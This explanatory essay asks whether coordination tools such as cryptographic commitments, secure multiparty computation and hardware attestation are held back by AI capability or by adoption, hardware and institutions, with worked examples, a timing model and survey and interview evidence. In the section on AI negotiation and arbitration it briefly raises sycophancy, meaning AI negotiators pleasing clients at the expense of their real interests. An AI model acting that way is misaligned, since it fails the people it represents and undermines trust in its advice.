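# Are Adoption, Hardware and Institutions, Rather Than AI Capability, Holding Back Coordination Tools?

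## The three kinds of tool and what each needs in order to work

A coordination tool is a technique that helps parties reach, keep or check an agreement when they do not fully trust each other. Cryptographers and chip makers have built several, but most are still rare outside a few industries. People who fund and study these tools disagree about whether they are held back by the limits of current AI or by a lack of buyers, standards, chips, money and political consent.

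The tools come in three kinds. Cryptographic commitments, often used with zero-knowledge proofs, let a party fix a claim now and back it up later. Secure computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing that data to one another. Hardware attestation lets someone check remotely what a computer is running. Auctioneers, tax offices and banks have uses for these tools, and governments might use them to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

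### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

When two companies must each name a price for the same contract, whichever sends its price first gives the other an advantage. A cryptographic commitment removes this problem by acting as a digital sealed envelope. The sender fixes a value without showing it, and when the sender reveals it later, anyone can check that it matches the commitment.

The usual way to make one relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256) and that nobody knows how to run backwards. A company that wants to bid 340 picks a long random number *r*, writes it after the bid, and publishes the hash of the two together:

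*c* = H(340 ‖ *r*)

The company keeps its bid, 340, and its random number, *r*, to itself until both companies have published their hashes. Each then reveals its bid and random number, and the other runs the same hash function on them. If the output matches the published hash, the bid stands.

The scheme has two properties, which cryptographers call hiding and binding. Hiding means that *c* reveals nothing about the bid. This depends on the random number *r*, because without it a rival could hash every whole number up to 10,000 in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. Binding means that the company cannot later change its bid. To switch to 310, it would need another random number that gives the same *c*, and finding any two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best general method.

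No scheme can make both properties absolute. If an envelope hides its contents perfectly, every possible bid must fit *c* for some *r*, and a party with unlimited computing power could search for the *r* that opens the envelope to 310. So one of the two guarantees always depends on a search taking too long to finish.

Secrecy alone does not make an auction fair either. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018), in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, point out that a rival must also be unable to turn a hidden bid of *n* dollars into a hidden bid of *n* + 1. The simple hash above has a similar weakness, since a rival could submit a copy of *c* and wait for the original bidder to open theirs. Including the bidder's name in the hash prevents this.

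A commitment also cannot force its sender to open it or to do anything else. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind a funding programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), uses the word in its wider economic sense. There, a "credible commitment" is a verifiable way of binding oneself to a future course of action, such as erasing a memory. A hash can prove what a party promised, but making the party keep the promise requires another mechanism.

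A commitment also discloses either everything or nothing, depending on whether it has been opened. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. A customer can prove an age of at least 21 without giving a date of birth, and a company can prove that a committed amount is above 100 without giving the amount. In many such proofs, the prover commits to a scrambled version of the secret and the checker picks at random which part to open. A bluffing prover gets caught half the time in each round, so the chance of bluffing through forty rounds is about one in a trillion. The UN (2023), in a handbook on privacy-preserving computation for statistics offices, lists three properties that a proof must have: an honest prover with a true statement convinces the checker (completeness), a false statement fails (soundness), and the checker learns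 only that the statement is true (zero-knowledge). When the handbook's editors wrote, around 2019, the most compact proofs took up a few hundred bytes and could be checked in a few milliseconds, but producing one took several orders of magnitude longer than doing the calculation without a proof. A proof can be valid even if the birth date behind it is invented, so somebody the checker trusts, such as a passport office, has to sign the data first.

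### Secure computation

Secure computation covers secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption. In secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input hidden. The easiest case, addition, is enough to show the idea.

Three employers want to know their combined monthly payroll, but none will show its figure to the others (employers in Boston have done this with real pay data). Employer A pays 412, B pays 275 and C pays 538, in thousands of dollars. They set up three servers under separate control and agree that all arithmetic will wrap around at 10,000, so that 9,999 plus 1 gives 0.

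Employer A draws two random numbers between 0 and 9,999 and gets 7,316 and 4,905. It works out the third number that brings the total to 412 on the clock. Subtracting the two random numbers from 412 gives −11,809, and adding two full turns of the clock, or 20,000, gives 8,191. These three numbers are A's shares. A sends one to each server, and B and C do the same with their own figures.

| | Payroll (secret) | Share to server 1 | Share to server 2 | Share to server 3 |
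|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 412 | 7,316 | 4,905 | 8,191 |
| Employer B | 275 | 1,048 | 6,630 | 2,597 |
| Employer C | 538 | 9,527 | 3,364 | 7,647 |
| Sum on the clock | | 7,891 | 4,899 | 8,435 |

Each server adds up the shares it holds and publishes only that sum. The three published sums add up to 21,225, which is 1,225 on the clock, the same as 412 + 275 + 538.

Recovering employer A's payroll figure, 412, takes all three shares. The operator of server 1 sees only 7,316 from A, which A drew at random before the payroll entered the calculation, so it would have been just as likely if A paid 900 or 9,000. Server 3's share does depend on the payroll, but A computed it by subtracting random numbers from 412, wrapping around at 10,000, so every possible value was equally likely. Two operators who pool their shares still learn nothing about the payroll. Servers 1 and 2 together hold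 7,316 and 4,905 from A, but the missing share could be any of 10,000 numbers, each of which fits a different payroll.

Evans and colleagues define a (*t*, *n*) secret-sharing scheme as one that splits a secret into *n* shares, any *t* of which can recover it. Any given set of fewer than *t* shares is exactly as likely to occur under one secret as under any other. In the payroll example, *t* and *n* are both 3, so the shares on one or two servers contain no information about the secret, and no amount of computing power would help an attacker who obtained them. This guarantee is stronger than the hash commitment's, but it fails completely if all three operators collude.

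The protocol hides each employer's payroll, but not what others can work out from the total. Employer A can subtract its own 412 from 1,225 and learn that B and C pay 813 between them. If only two employers had taken part, each would have learned the other's exact payroll. The protocol also doesn't stop C from entering a false figure of 200. Both limits are by design. The standard test of security compares the real protocol with an imaginary one in which everyone gives their inputs to a fully trusted outsider, who announces the answer. A protocol passes if an attacker can achieve nothing in the real version that would be impossible in the imaginary one. The trusted outsider would also accept a false payroll figure and announce a revealing total.

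Multiplication is harder than addition. If two secret numbers *x* and *y* are each split into three shares, their product is (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃), which has nine terms. Each server holds one share of each number, so it can compute only one term by itself. The other six terms mix shares from different servers, so the servers have to exchange disguised messages to compute them. Comparisons and divisions need many multiplications, and this traffic takes up most of the running time. According to the UN handbook, one can estimate the running time fairly accurately from communication alone. It put the slowdown for general database queries at up to 10,000 times, also as of around 2019.

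Those numbers had already fallen a lot. In 2004, Fairplay, the first notable general-purpose implementation, needed more than seven seconds to find the median of two sorted lists of ten small numbers each. Evans and colleagues estimate that speeds then rose by more than five orders of magnitude.

The payroll protocol also assumes that the servers follow the rules, even if their operators are curious about the data. A server that published a false sum would spoil the total without anyone noticing. Stronger protocols catch such cheating, sometimes with zero-knowledge proofs, but are slower. According to the UN handbook, when most of the computing parties are dishonest, inputs can stay private and outputs correct, but no protocol can ensure that everyone who should get the result does. A party could take the answer and disconnect. This is a serious gap for rivals settling a bargain, and a reason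 to involve more than two computing parties.

Homomorphic encryption serves a similar purpose by allowing calculation on data that stay encrypted. The owner encrypts the data, another party computes on the encrypted version and returns an encrypted answer, and the owner decrypts it. A toy version of RSA, an encryption method from the 1970s, shows that this is possible. It encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Somebody who sees only 8 and 31 can multiply them and take the remainder, which gives 17. This is the encryption of 8, the product of 2 and 4. RSA supports only multiplication. A *fully* homomorphic scheme also needs addition, because any calculation can be built from the two, and Craig Gentry found the first such scheme in 2009. The technique suits a single owner who wants to rent somebody else's computer. If several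 parties encrypt their data under one key, whoever holds the key can read all of it, unless they split the key into shares as the employers split their payrolls. When Evans and colleagues compared the two techniques in 2018, homomorphic encryption was thousands of times slower than multiparty computation in typical settings. On its own, it also gives the owner no proof that the other party ran the right calculation.

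### Trusted hardware and attestation

The third family replaces most of the mathematics with a specially built chip. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed to hide the code and data inside it from the machine's operator. Other programs and the operating system cannot read its memory. The calculation inside runs on unencrypted data, so it is much faster than multiparty computation. The UN handbook reported slowdowns of up to 20% on small data sets and six to eight times on those near a gigabyte, compared with thousands of times for multiparty computation.

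A hospital that sends records to such a machine cannot see it, so the hospital needs evidence that the protected area exists and that the agreed program is running in it. Hardware attestation provides this evidence through a signed statement from the chip about its hardware and software.

The process starts in the factory, where the maker puts a cryptographic key into the chip. The private half of the key produces signatures, and anyone can check them with the public half. NVIDIA, whose processors train many of the world's AI models, says that one of its network switches arrives with an attestation key already installed, with the private half in a security chip that signs the reports. A chain of certificates connects the key to the company. NVIDIA's root certificate certifies an intermediate one, which certifies an authority at the manufacturing facility, which certifies the individual device.

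When the machine starts, it computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads. Changing a single character of the software produces a completely different hash. For the BlueField-3 network processor, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* specifies one hash that covers the hardware configuration and the first piece of changeable firmware, and another that covers the firmware that runs afterwards.

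The checker then sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together and returns them. The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an operator could record an accurate report on Monday, load different software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again.

The report still has to be checked. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, gives the order of the checks for one generation of the company's AI processors. The checker first follows the certificates up to the maker and confirms that none has been revoked. It then uses the certified key to test the signature on the report, and finally compares the measurements with reference values for approved software. The nonce must also match, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes a separate true-or-false entry for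 it. If the report passes, the hospital can send the key that decrypts its records over a private channel, and only to the protected area.

The hospital can leave the checking to another party. *RFC 9334*, an architecture that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, separates three roles: an attester that produces evidence about itself, a verifier that assesses the evidence, and a relying party that decides how to act on that assessment. A bank that refuses to transact with a system in an unknown state is a relying party.

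The checker still has to trust quite a few people, and most of them work for the maker. If the company or someone in its factory kept a copy of a private key, that person could sign reports for a machine that does not exist. The customer cannot choose another guarantor, at least on the security controllers for which NVIDIA rules out certificates from anyone else. The maker also supplies the reference values. When Intel's processors are combined with NVIDIA's in the arrangement Intel documents, an NVIDIA service compares the evidence with "golden measurements" that NVIDIA itself stores. A matching hash identifies the software but does not show that it is any good, so somebody has to have read the code. A developer outside the company had to ask what the driver measurements cover, which is the question in the forum post's title.

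The party under inspection also holds the chip itself, and researchers have bypassed such chips' protections in the laboratory. According to ARIA, secure hardware is practical today but offers weaker guarantees than cryptography, which is not yet practical for many uses. Trusting the chip maker is probably fine for a company renting a cloud server, but two governments may find it much harder, particularly if the maker is subject to the laws of one of them.

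### What the tools need besides mathematics

None of the three families requires a capable AI model in its basic form. Hashing a bid, adding shares and checking a signature are fixed procedures. Danish sugar-beet farmers sold production contracts through multiparty computation in January 2008, with the country's only beet processor, the farmers' association and a research team each running one part of the protocol. ARIA proposes to work on coordination separately from intelligence, starting even with "stupid" agents, though this is a funder's working assumption that the programme has yet to test. In their basic form, all of these tools handle only conditions that can be written as an exact calculation, such as a total, a threshold or a match between two hashes. Whether a pile of documents shows that a party broke an agreement can't be written that way, and the case for waiting for better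 AI starts with conditions of this kind.

The basic forms have other requirements, most obviously that the other side takes part. Evans and colleagues observe that deployment also requires persuading decision makers who are responsible for sensitive data and have no training in cryptography. They also found that organisations typically adopted multiparty computation to do something otherwise impossible, and seldom to add privacy to a service that already worked. This means fewer people are willing to pay for it.

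Common formats are arriving slowly. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC fixed the vocabulary of multiparty computation in July 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023), then published a standard for the kind that uses secret sharing (ISO/IEC, 2024). The general part of the standard for fully homomorphic encryption was still a draft in mid-2026, according to ISO/IEC. In the United States, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited cryptographers to submit reference designs for splitting keys among several parties, for homomorphic encryption and for zero-knowledge proofs. The submissions may lead to recommendations later, but the call does not set a standard. By October NIST had listed 60 preliminary submissions, more than a dozen with a warning about patents, and had not confirmed a deadline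 for the full versions.

Until common formats exist, each project builds its own. ARIA says private data sharing currently relies on custom legal agreements and specialist tools, which a small clinic, unlike a large drug company, cannot afford.

The law alone can determine whether a tool can be used. In 2015 an Estonian project used multiparty computation to link 10 million tax records with 600,000 education records, which privacy law had kept apart. According to the UN handbook, the country's data protection agency examined the system and concluded that it processed no personal data. If the agency had reached the opposite conclusion about the same system, it would have stopped the project.

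The table compares these needs. Some entries are inferred from how the tools work rather than from recorded deployments, especially the one on the legal standing of attestation reports.

| Need | Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs | Secure computation | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparties who join | Someone who will check the proof and act on it; often an issuer who signs the underlying data | Every holder of relevant data, and server operators who will not collude | The machine's owner, the chip maker and a verifier |
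| Common formats | An agreed hash function, proof system and wording of the statement | An agreed protocol, and data fields that mean the same thing to everyone | Shared formats for evidence and for reference measurements |
| Suitable chips | Ordinary ones | Ordinary ones; accelerators help with homomorphic encryption | Chips with a key from the factory and, for private data, a trusted execution environment |
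| Legal recognition | A contract or court that accepts an opened commitment or a valid proof | A regulator's ruling on whether the calculation discloses the data | A contract or treaty that accepts a signed report as evidence |
| Someone to pay | For expert design and the prover's computing time | For servers, network traffic, specialists and long talks with the participants | For newer chips, the checking service and upkeep of the reference values |

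## The argument about bottlenecks and the order in which AI capabilities arrive

Someone who wants coordination tools to be used more widely could spend money on standards, legal work and chips, or on AI that does the harder parts of the job, such as negotiating and judging evidence. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue mainly for working on the AI. Sceptics answer that the AI will be ready years before the standards, chips and legal approvals, so having it sooner wouldn't help.

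### The case for speeding up helpful AI

AI progress brings both dangers and ways of dealing with them, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt care about which comes first. Suppose AI models become able to help someone design a pandemic virus. If DNA suppliers already use an AI system to screen orders, the designer may never get the virus made. If the screening starts six months after the models gain this ability, the designer has six months to try. Bringing the screening forward by seven months would close that gap.

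Their list of helpful applications includes several coordination tools: software that negotiates for companies or governments, systems that check compliance with a treaty, and AI inspectors that could examine secret material without leaking it. They hope such tools might help AI developers and governments agree to go slowly where they would otherwise race. They also warn that a small group could use the same tools to hold on to power, and that tools for making binding commitments could also be used to make binding threats.

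They think nobody is likely to bring a valuable application forward by decades, because companies will build most such applications soon after they become possible. The gain might be a few weeks or months for an obviously profitable application, and it could be a year or more where profits are small or few people have thought of the idea. They think even a few months could matter when AI is changing quickly.

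Most of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's advice concerns the AI itself. For example, a funder could help improve negotiation software by paying for a benchmark, a standard test that developers can train their models against. Others could collect specialised training data, build scaffolding (software around a model that extends what it can do) or persuade AI companies to set aside computing power. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30% of the people who work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should already be focusing on speeding up such applications.

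Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) address the objection that efforts to speed up AI tools may make no lasting difference. A company might have built the same tool a year later anyway, or cheaper AI might soon let anyone copy the work in an afternoon. The approach might also become obsolete, as earlier translation software did when deep learning arrived. A speed-up is still worth having if it comes at a crucial moment or if early progress compounds. The appendices therefore recommend applications that the market neglects and work that AI will be slow to automate, such as work that depends on human input. Persuading a regulator or training a treaty inspectorate seems to meet both criteria, so this advice partly supports working on deployment.

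Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also concede part of the sceptics' case, writing that for some applications the main obstacle to adoption lies outside the AI technology. They suggest better user interfaces or more accessible versions of existing products, and efforts to build demand, such as creating a trusted brand or preparing important institutions to adopt a tool quickly. They also recommend complementary technology, such as privacy systems, without which some cautious users would refuse to use an AI application at all. Secure computation and trusted hardware are systems of this kind. The dispute is therefore about how many tools face such obstacles, and whether they include the most valuable ones.

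### The thesis in steps

A bottleneck, in the sense that matters here, is the input whose earlier arrival would bring a tool into use sooner, when earlier arrival of the others would not. The sceptics' argument can then be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A coordination tool comes into use only when three inputs are ready: any AI capability it needs, the hardware, and the institutions (standards, buyers, legal approval and political consent).
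2. For most valuable coordination tools, the AI capability is ready now or will be ready well before the hardware and the institutions.
3. Bringing the AI capability forward does not bring the hardware or the institutions forward.
4. Money and effort can bring the hardware and the institutions forward.
5. Therefore, people who want these tools in use sooner should invest in deployment, and the order in which AI capabilities arrive matters much less.

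Deployment here means everything between a working technique and its routine use. If the first three premises are true, faster AI progress would not bring most of the tools closer to routine use. The advice to invest in deployment also depends on premise 4, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) supports that premise for one important case. Harack argues that investing now in ways to verify AI agreements can reduce the costs and security concerns of verification, and so widen the range of agreements governments can make later.

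Premise 1 is a simplification, because most tools come in versions. Two colleagues can already use a chatbot to agree on the office temperature, but two governments would want far more before using one to negotiate a treaty. Each version has its own requirements and becomes usable at its own time, so a claim that "negotiation tools" have a particular bottleneck is too vague to test.

The conclusion also makes two claims, which the premises don't support equally well. Whether deployment is the better investment depends on what each option costs. Whether the order of AI capabilities matters depends on when dangers arrive as well as when tools do, and none of the four premises mentions dangers.

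### A simple timing model

An illustration with invented dates makes this easier to see. Suppose that a tool needs an AI capability that arrives in month 12, hardware that arrives in month 48 and institutions that are ready in month 60. The tool becomes usable when the last of the three is in place:

*usable date* = max(12, 48, 60) = 60

The danger that the tool is meant to address arrives in month 56, so the tool is four months late.

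If researchers deliver the capability six months sooner, in month 6, the tool still comes into use in month 60, because the institutions aren't ready until then. If the institutions are ready six months sooner instead, the tool comes into use in month 54, two months before the danger. Speeding up the institutions further helps only until they are ready by month 48, when the chips arrive. If regulators approved the tool earlier than that, it would still have to wait for its chips, so any further gain has to come from getting the chips sooner.

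This example illustrates the sceptics' argument, but it assumes that institutions start work without waiting for the AI. Suppose instead that no regulator or buyer will start until someone has shown them the capability working, and that they then need 48 months. At the original pace, the tool still arrives in month 60, since 12 + 48 is also 60. But if the capability arrives the same six months sooner, the institutions can start in month 6 and finish in month 54. The tool then arrives two months before the danger instead of four months after it.

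| Change | Institutions prepare without waiting | Institutions wait for a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usable in month 60, 4 months late | Usable in month 60, 4 months late |
| Capability 6 months sooner | Month 60, 4 months late | Month 54, 2 months early |
| Hardware 6 months sooner | Month 60, 4 months late | Month 60, 4 months late |
| Institutional work 6 months shorter | Month 54, 2 months early | Month 54, 2 months early |
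| Institutional work 18 months shorter | Month 48, 8 months early | Month 48, 8 months early |
| Danger 6 months later | Month 60, 2 months early | Month 60, 2 months early |
| Capability and danger both 6 months sooner | Month 60, 10 months late | Month 54, 4 months late |

When institutions wait for a demonstration, premise 3 is false. A month saved on the capability is then worth as much as a month saved on the institutions, and the tool has no single bottleneck.

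Starting some of the work before the AI exists would also reduce the dependence. Perhaps 30 of the 48 months go on drafting standards and settling legal terms, which people can do in advance, and only the last 18 require a working system to test. If the drafting starts in month 0, it ends in month 30 and the tests end in month 48, twelve months earlier than otherwise, without any faster AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's advice to prepare institutions in advance would have this effect, and it would also reduce the benefit of a later speed-up in capability.

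Delaying the danger by six months puts the tool two months ahead in both columns. So even if the thesis is right about what holds the tools back, the timing of dangerous capabilities still matters. In the last row, AI progress as a whole speeds up by six months, which moves the danger to month 50. If institutions keep to their own schedule, the tool then arrives ten months late instead of four. Someone who believes that institutions are slow and that AI can't hurry them therefore has more reason to worry about fast AI progress.

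Delay may be much harder to achieve, though. Forethought argues in its appendices that one determined team can speed something up, whereas a slowdown needs many people to agree, and other investors may step in if some hold back. It also classes negotiation tools as peripheral to AI progress in general, so building them should do little to make the danger arrive sooner.

The three dates are uncertain. If they are also independent, moving one forward by a month brings the tool forward, on average, by a month times the probability that this input arrives last. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 70% chance that institutions will be last, 20% for hardware and 10% for capability. Speeding up institutions by a month would then bring the tool forward by about three weeks on average, while speeding up capability by a month would bring it forward by about three days. Capability is still the better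 purchase if speeding up institutions by a month costs more than seven times as much as speeding up capability by a month. The conclusion in step 5 needs an estimate of these costs, which the premises do not supply.

### Why technologies spread slowly

Research on how technologies spread provides the strongest general support for premises 2 and 3. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, apply it to AI in an essay and a newsletter, both titled AI as Normal Technology. They describe four stages by which a laboratory result comes to affect society. First, developers improve what models can do. Companies then turn the models into products. Next, users learn what the products are good for and change their habits. Finally, organisations and lawmakers change their structures and rules, which often requires many parties to act together.

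Each stage can move only so fast, and better models speed up only some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe changes in user habits as slow but fairly predictable. Institutional reform is much less predictable, and their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernise are plain. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, presented at a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Because benefits and harms both come from use, he and Kapoor conclude that people should worry less about the speed of AI development and work more on the later stages.

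The standard historical case is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. According to a short History News Network account of his work, light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Factories at the time were tall buildings arranged around one huge steam engine, which drove every machine through belts running at a single speed. When owners first switched to electricity, many just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the belts.

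The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor, but factories adopted it only in the 1920s. By then, electric lighting and motors had reached about half of their potential users, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*, an essay that quotes David at length. David argues that factories waited because their old plants still worked, so replacing them did not pay. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright describe about three decades of sluggish productivity in American manufacturing, followed by growth of more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. They reject a purely technological explanation of the surge and contrast the American experience with Britain's.

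This history fits the model because the capability arrived first and the complements determined when it spread. It fits coordination tools less well. Factory owners had working steam plants to write off, whereas Evans and colleagues found that organisations usually adopt multiparty computation for something new. That removes one cause of delay, but it also means there is no existing budget to draw on. A factory owner could also install motors without anyone else's agreement, whereas a company that wants to compare payrolls securely needs other companies to join, and a government that wants to check a treaty needs its rival's consent. Coordination tools may therefore take longer to spread than electrification did.

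The theory also applies to dangers, where it fits awkwardly with the bottleneck thesis. If harms come only from use, and use spreads slowly, the danger in the model might not arrive until month 90, so a tool that arrives in month 60 would be early enough. The tool would be too late only if dangerous uses spread faster than protective ones. That seems plausible for some dangers, because a single laboratory or criminal can do serious damage without waiting for others to agree on standards. It is less plausible where the attacker also needs rare materials and practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about the speed of AI development depends on how common the first kind of danger is.

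They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. But they expect the external limits to hold even then, since an AI cannot remove a legal or organisational barrier by improving its own design.

### The reply from AI's fast uptake

Many people think that AI has already broken this pattern. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports a series of national surveys in the United States, found that 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2026, and 40.5% of employed people were using it for work. Generative AI took a third of the time that the personal computer did to reach a similar level of adoption at work. In the euro area, 44% of employed people in a European Central Bank survey use AI at work at least weekly and about 18% use it daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro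 area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026).

In the same American survey, however, workers used generative AI for 5.3% of all working hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week averaged over everyone, and it saved 2.1% of working time. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They found users across many occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half of the workers had adopted it. Since people doing nearly the same job have access to similar models, differences in AI capability cannot explain much of the gap between those who use it and those who don't.

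*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among companies, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms actively used AI, and more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Models were much weaker for part of that period, so this is little evidence of what current ones will do. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years.

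Both camps can cite these numbers. Those who expect fast change can say that hundreds of millions of people took up a new tool within a few years, much faster than electric motors spread. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that releasing a capability is only one step in its spread. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This product change removed a barrier to use, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list that sort of remedy under non-AI obstacles.

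For coordination tools, it matters more that a chatbot is useful to its first user. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in criticizing a popular chart that shows ChatGPT gaining users faster than Instagram or Facebook did. A social network is worth little until other people join, so it starts slowly. Most coordination tools have the same problem, and some also need a regulator's permission. An office worker's decision to try a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how quickly two rival companies, or two governments, would adopt a joint system. The surveys do weaken one part of the slow-diffusion case, because they show that getting access to AI and learning to use it need not take decades. Those two delays may be short if a coordination tool can run inside software that both sides already use, but getting both sides and their lawyers to agree would still take time.

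AI may also shorten the later stages directly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect cheap machine reasoning to get around other bottlenecks, for instance by exploring many possible agreements and working out what different coalitions would think of each. To the extent that this works, developing the capability sooner also brings the institutions sooner, as in the right-hand column of the table.

### Which tools lack what

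Premise 2 has to be assessed separately for each tool. The basic tools for sealed bids, payroll totals and attested computers satisfy it trivially because they need no AI. More ambitious tools use AI as a negotiator, judge or inspector. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) covers six of these and estimates how feasible each would be with current or near-term AI. The designers built no prototypes, so the estimates are informed guesses. They also date from earlier in 2026, and models have improved since, so the estimates about judgement and reliability in particular may be out of date.

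| Tool | What AI could already do | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation: finding common ground in a group | Interview members, summarise their views and propose next steps | A better experience than ordinary meetings, and resistance to people who try to game the system |
| Background networking: introducing people who could help each other | Find likely matches | Enough early users, and privacy rules that stop both surveillance and collusion |
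| Structured transparency: comparing an institution's public claims with its records | Do the core comparison with decent reliability | Very few false alarms across huge amounts of data, and often new laws on access |
| Automated negotiation: bargaining for each side through a neutral go-between | Handle low-stakes bargains | Security for high stakes, and AI that serves a client's real interests |
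| Automated arbitration: settling disputes | Read contracts, gather documents and explain a decision, at a basic level | Judgement in serious cases, handling of conflicting evidence, provable neutrality, public trust and recognition by courts |
| Confidential monitoring: checking a party's secrets for a counterparty | Support early prototypes | Very high reliability, hardware that both sides trust, and funding |

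Facilitation and networking tools fit the bottleneck thesis well. The designers thought that current AI could do most of the work, and the remaining obstacles are product design, privacy and getting enough users. They also expected companies to pay for both kinds of tool. A firm would therefore probably have built either one before long without outside funding, which is the problem Forethought's appendices describe. Public bodies may be an exception, because governments respond less to commercial incentives and the designers expected diplomats to adopt such tools later than businesses.

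Structured transparency falls between the two positions. An inspector who already has legal access to an agency's files could use the simple version now. The ambitious version would continuously monitor records that no outsider can currently see, and it might need legislation. The designers thought that legislators might be more willing to act after a demonstration that the technology was highly reliable. If so, the institutions would be waiting for that demonstration, and six months of faster progress on reliability could bring the law forward too. The designers also suggest testing such tools on old cases whose internal documents are now public, such as the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. That would provide a demonstration without any new law or access.

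Some of what AI needs for negotiation and arbitration is hard to classify as either capability or deployment. A more intelligent model would presumably be better at weighing conflicting evidence, but it would not necessarily be more loyal to its client. The designers worry about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to please its user in the short term at the expense of the user's real interests. Greater intelligence also does not prove to the losing side in a dispute that the model is neutral. Someone has to establish loyalty and neutrality through research and testing, and high-stakes negotiation also needs a level of computer security that the designers thought unavailable. A funder who sorts every project into "better AI" or "deployment" could easily miss these needs.

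Even perfect AI would not solve one problem in negotiation. Theorists have proved that no mediator can always make honesty the best strategy without giving up many worthwhile deals. A seller may still gain by overstating the lowest price it would accept. The designers hope only to make such lies rarely useful or hard to plan.

AI arbitration would also take institutions a long time to adopt. Courts must recognise the decisions, or the parties must write them into self-enforcing contracts, and people will want to watch the system handle small disputes before they trust it with large ones. The designers see this delay as a reason to start early, while the AI is still imperfect. One of their proposals is to run an AI arbitrator alongside a human one on real disputes, with only the human's decision counting. This would improve the AI while building its track record.

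Confidential monitoring is the hardest case for premise 2. An AI auditor would go through one party's private data, answer a few agreed questions for the other party, and then have its copy deleted. The inspected party might forge records, perhaps with AI, or build an entire false environment for the auditor to explore. The designers judged this technically difficult because the useful versions need very high reliability. Better AI could therefore make this tool available sooner, and they expected it to matter most in international agreements.

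But better AI would not be enough. The auditor would have to run on attested hardware that both sides trust, and new chips take years to design and install. Confidential monitoring also has too few buyers. It requires a large upfront investment, and its benefits spread across a whole society, so the designers doubt that commercial incentives will be enough and call for philanthropic and government money. Since companies are unlikely to rush to build it, outside money is also less likely to pay for work that would have happened anyway. The designers propose starting with smaller customers, such as a firm that wants to prove its finances to investors without handing over its accounts, or a manufacturer that wants to show that its goods are ethically sourced without naming its suppliers.

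## Interviews and field deployments: what users and project teams report

Since at least 2012, researchers have asked potential users of secure computation what puts them off, and several project teams have reported on their deployments. Nearly all of this work involved sums, comparisons and simple statistics. Users and teams rarely mention limited AI capability as an obstacle, as the bottleneck thesis predicts for tools that need no AI. Their reports are not evidence about AI arbitrators or AI treaty inspectors, which nobody in these studies was trying to use.

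### What interviewees name as obstacles

The earliest of these studies is UaESMC's *Requirements specification based on the interviews* (2012), from an EU-funded project to make multiparty computation usable. Between April and June 2012, three researchers interviewed 24 people in six countries, 15 of them in Estonia. They included statistics and tax specialists, a lawyer, people from banking, a dairy industry representative and security staff from Nokia. Each interviewee received a booklet of 12 illustrated examples beforehand, so most were reacting to an idea rather than to a product they had tried.

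The researchers sorted the obstacles into five groups: the law, explaining the technology to users and the public, the behaviour of users, the technology itself, and the handling of data. A Swedish interviewee said the country's tax office may either hand over data or refuse. The law had no provision for a partial answer, such as whether somebody's income exceeds a certain amount, and changing it could take years. For Estonian dairies, the obstacle was competition law, which restricts what rivals may learn about each other from the result, even if the inputs stay hidden.

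Some objections were more practical. An interviewee from Statistics Estonia said that a statistics office has to see all of its data to check their quality and match one database with another. A biomedical researcher doubted that Estonia had three suitable organisations to run the servers without any chance of collusion. Both problems recurred in later projects.

Several interviewees saw no need for the technique. One said that companies in a market as small as Estonian dairy already know everything they want and are allowed to know. The representative of Nord Pool Spot, an electricity exchange, said that its clients trusted it to do the calculations. These answers deserve some weight because the UaESMC team hoped to find uses.

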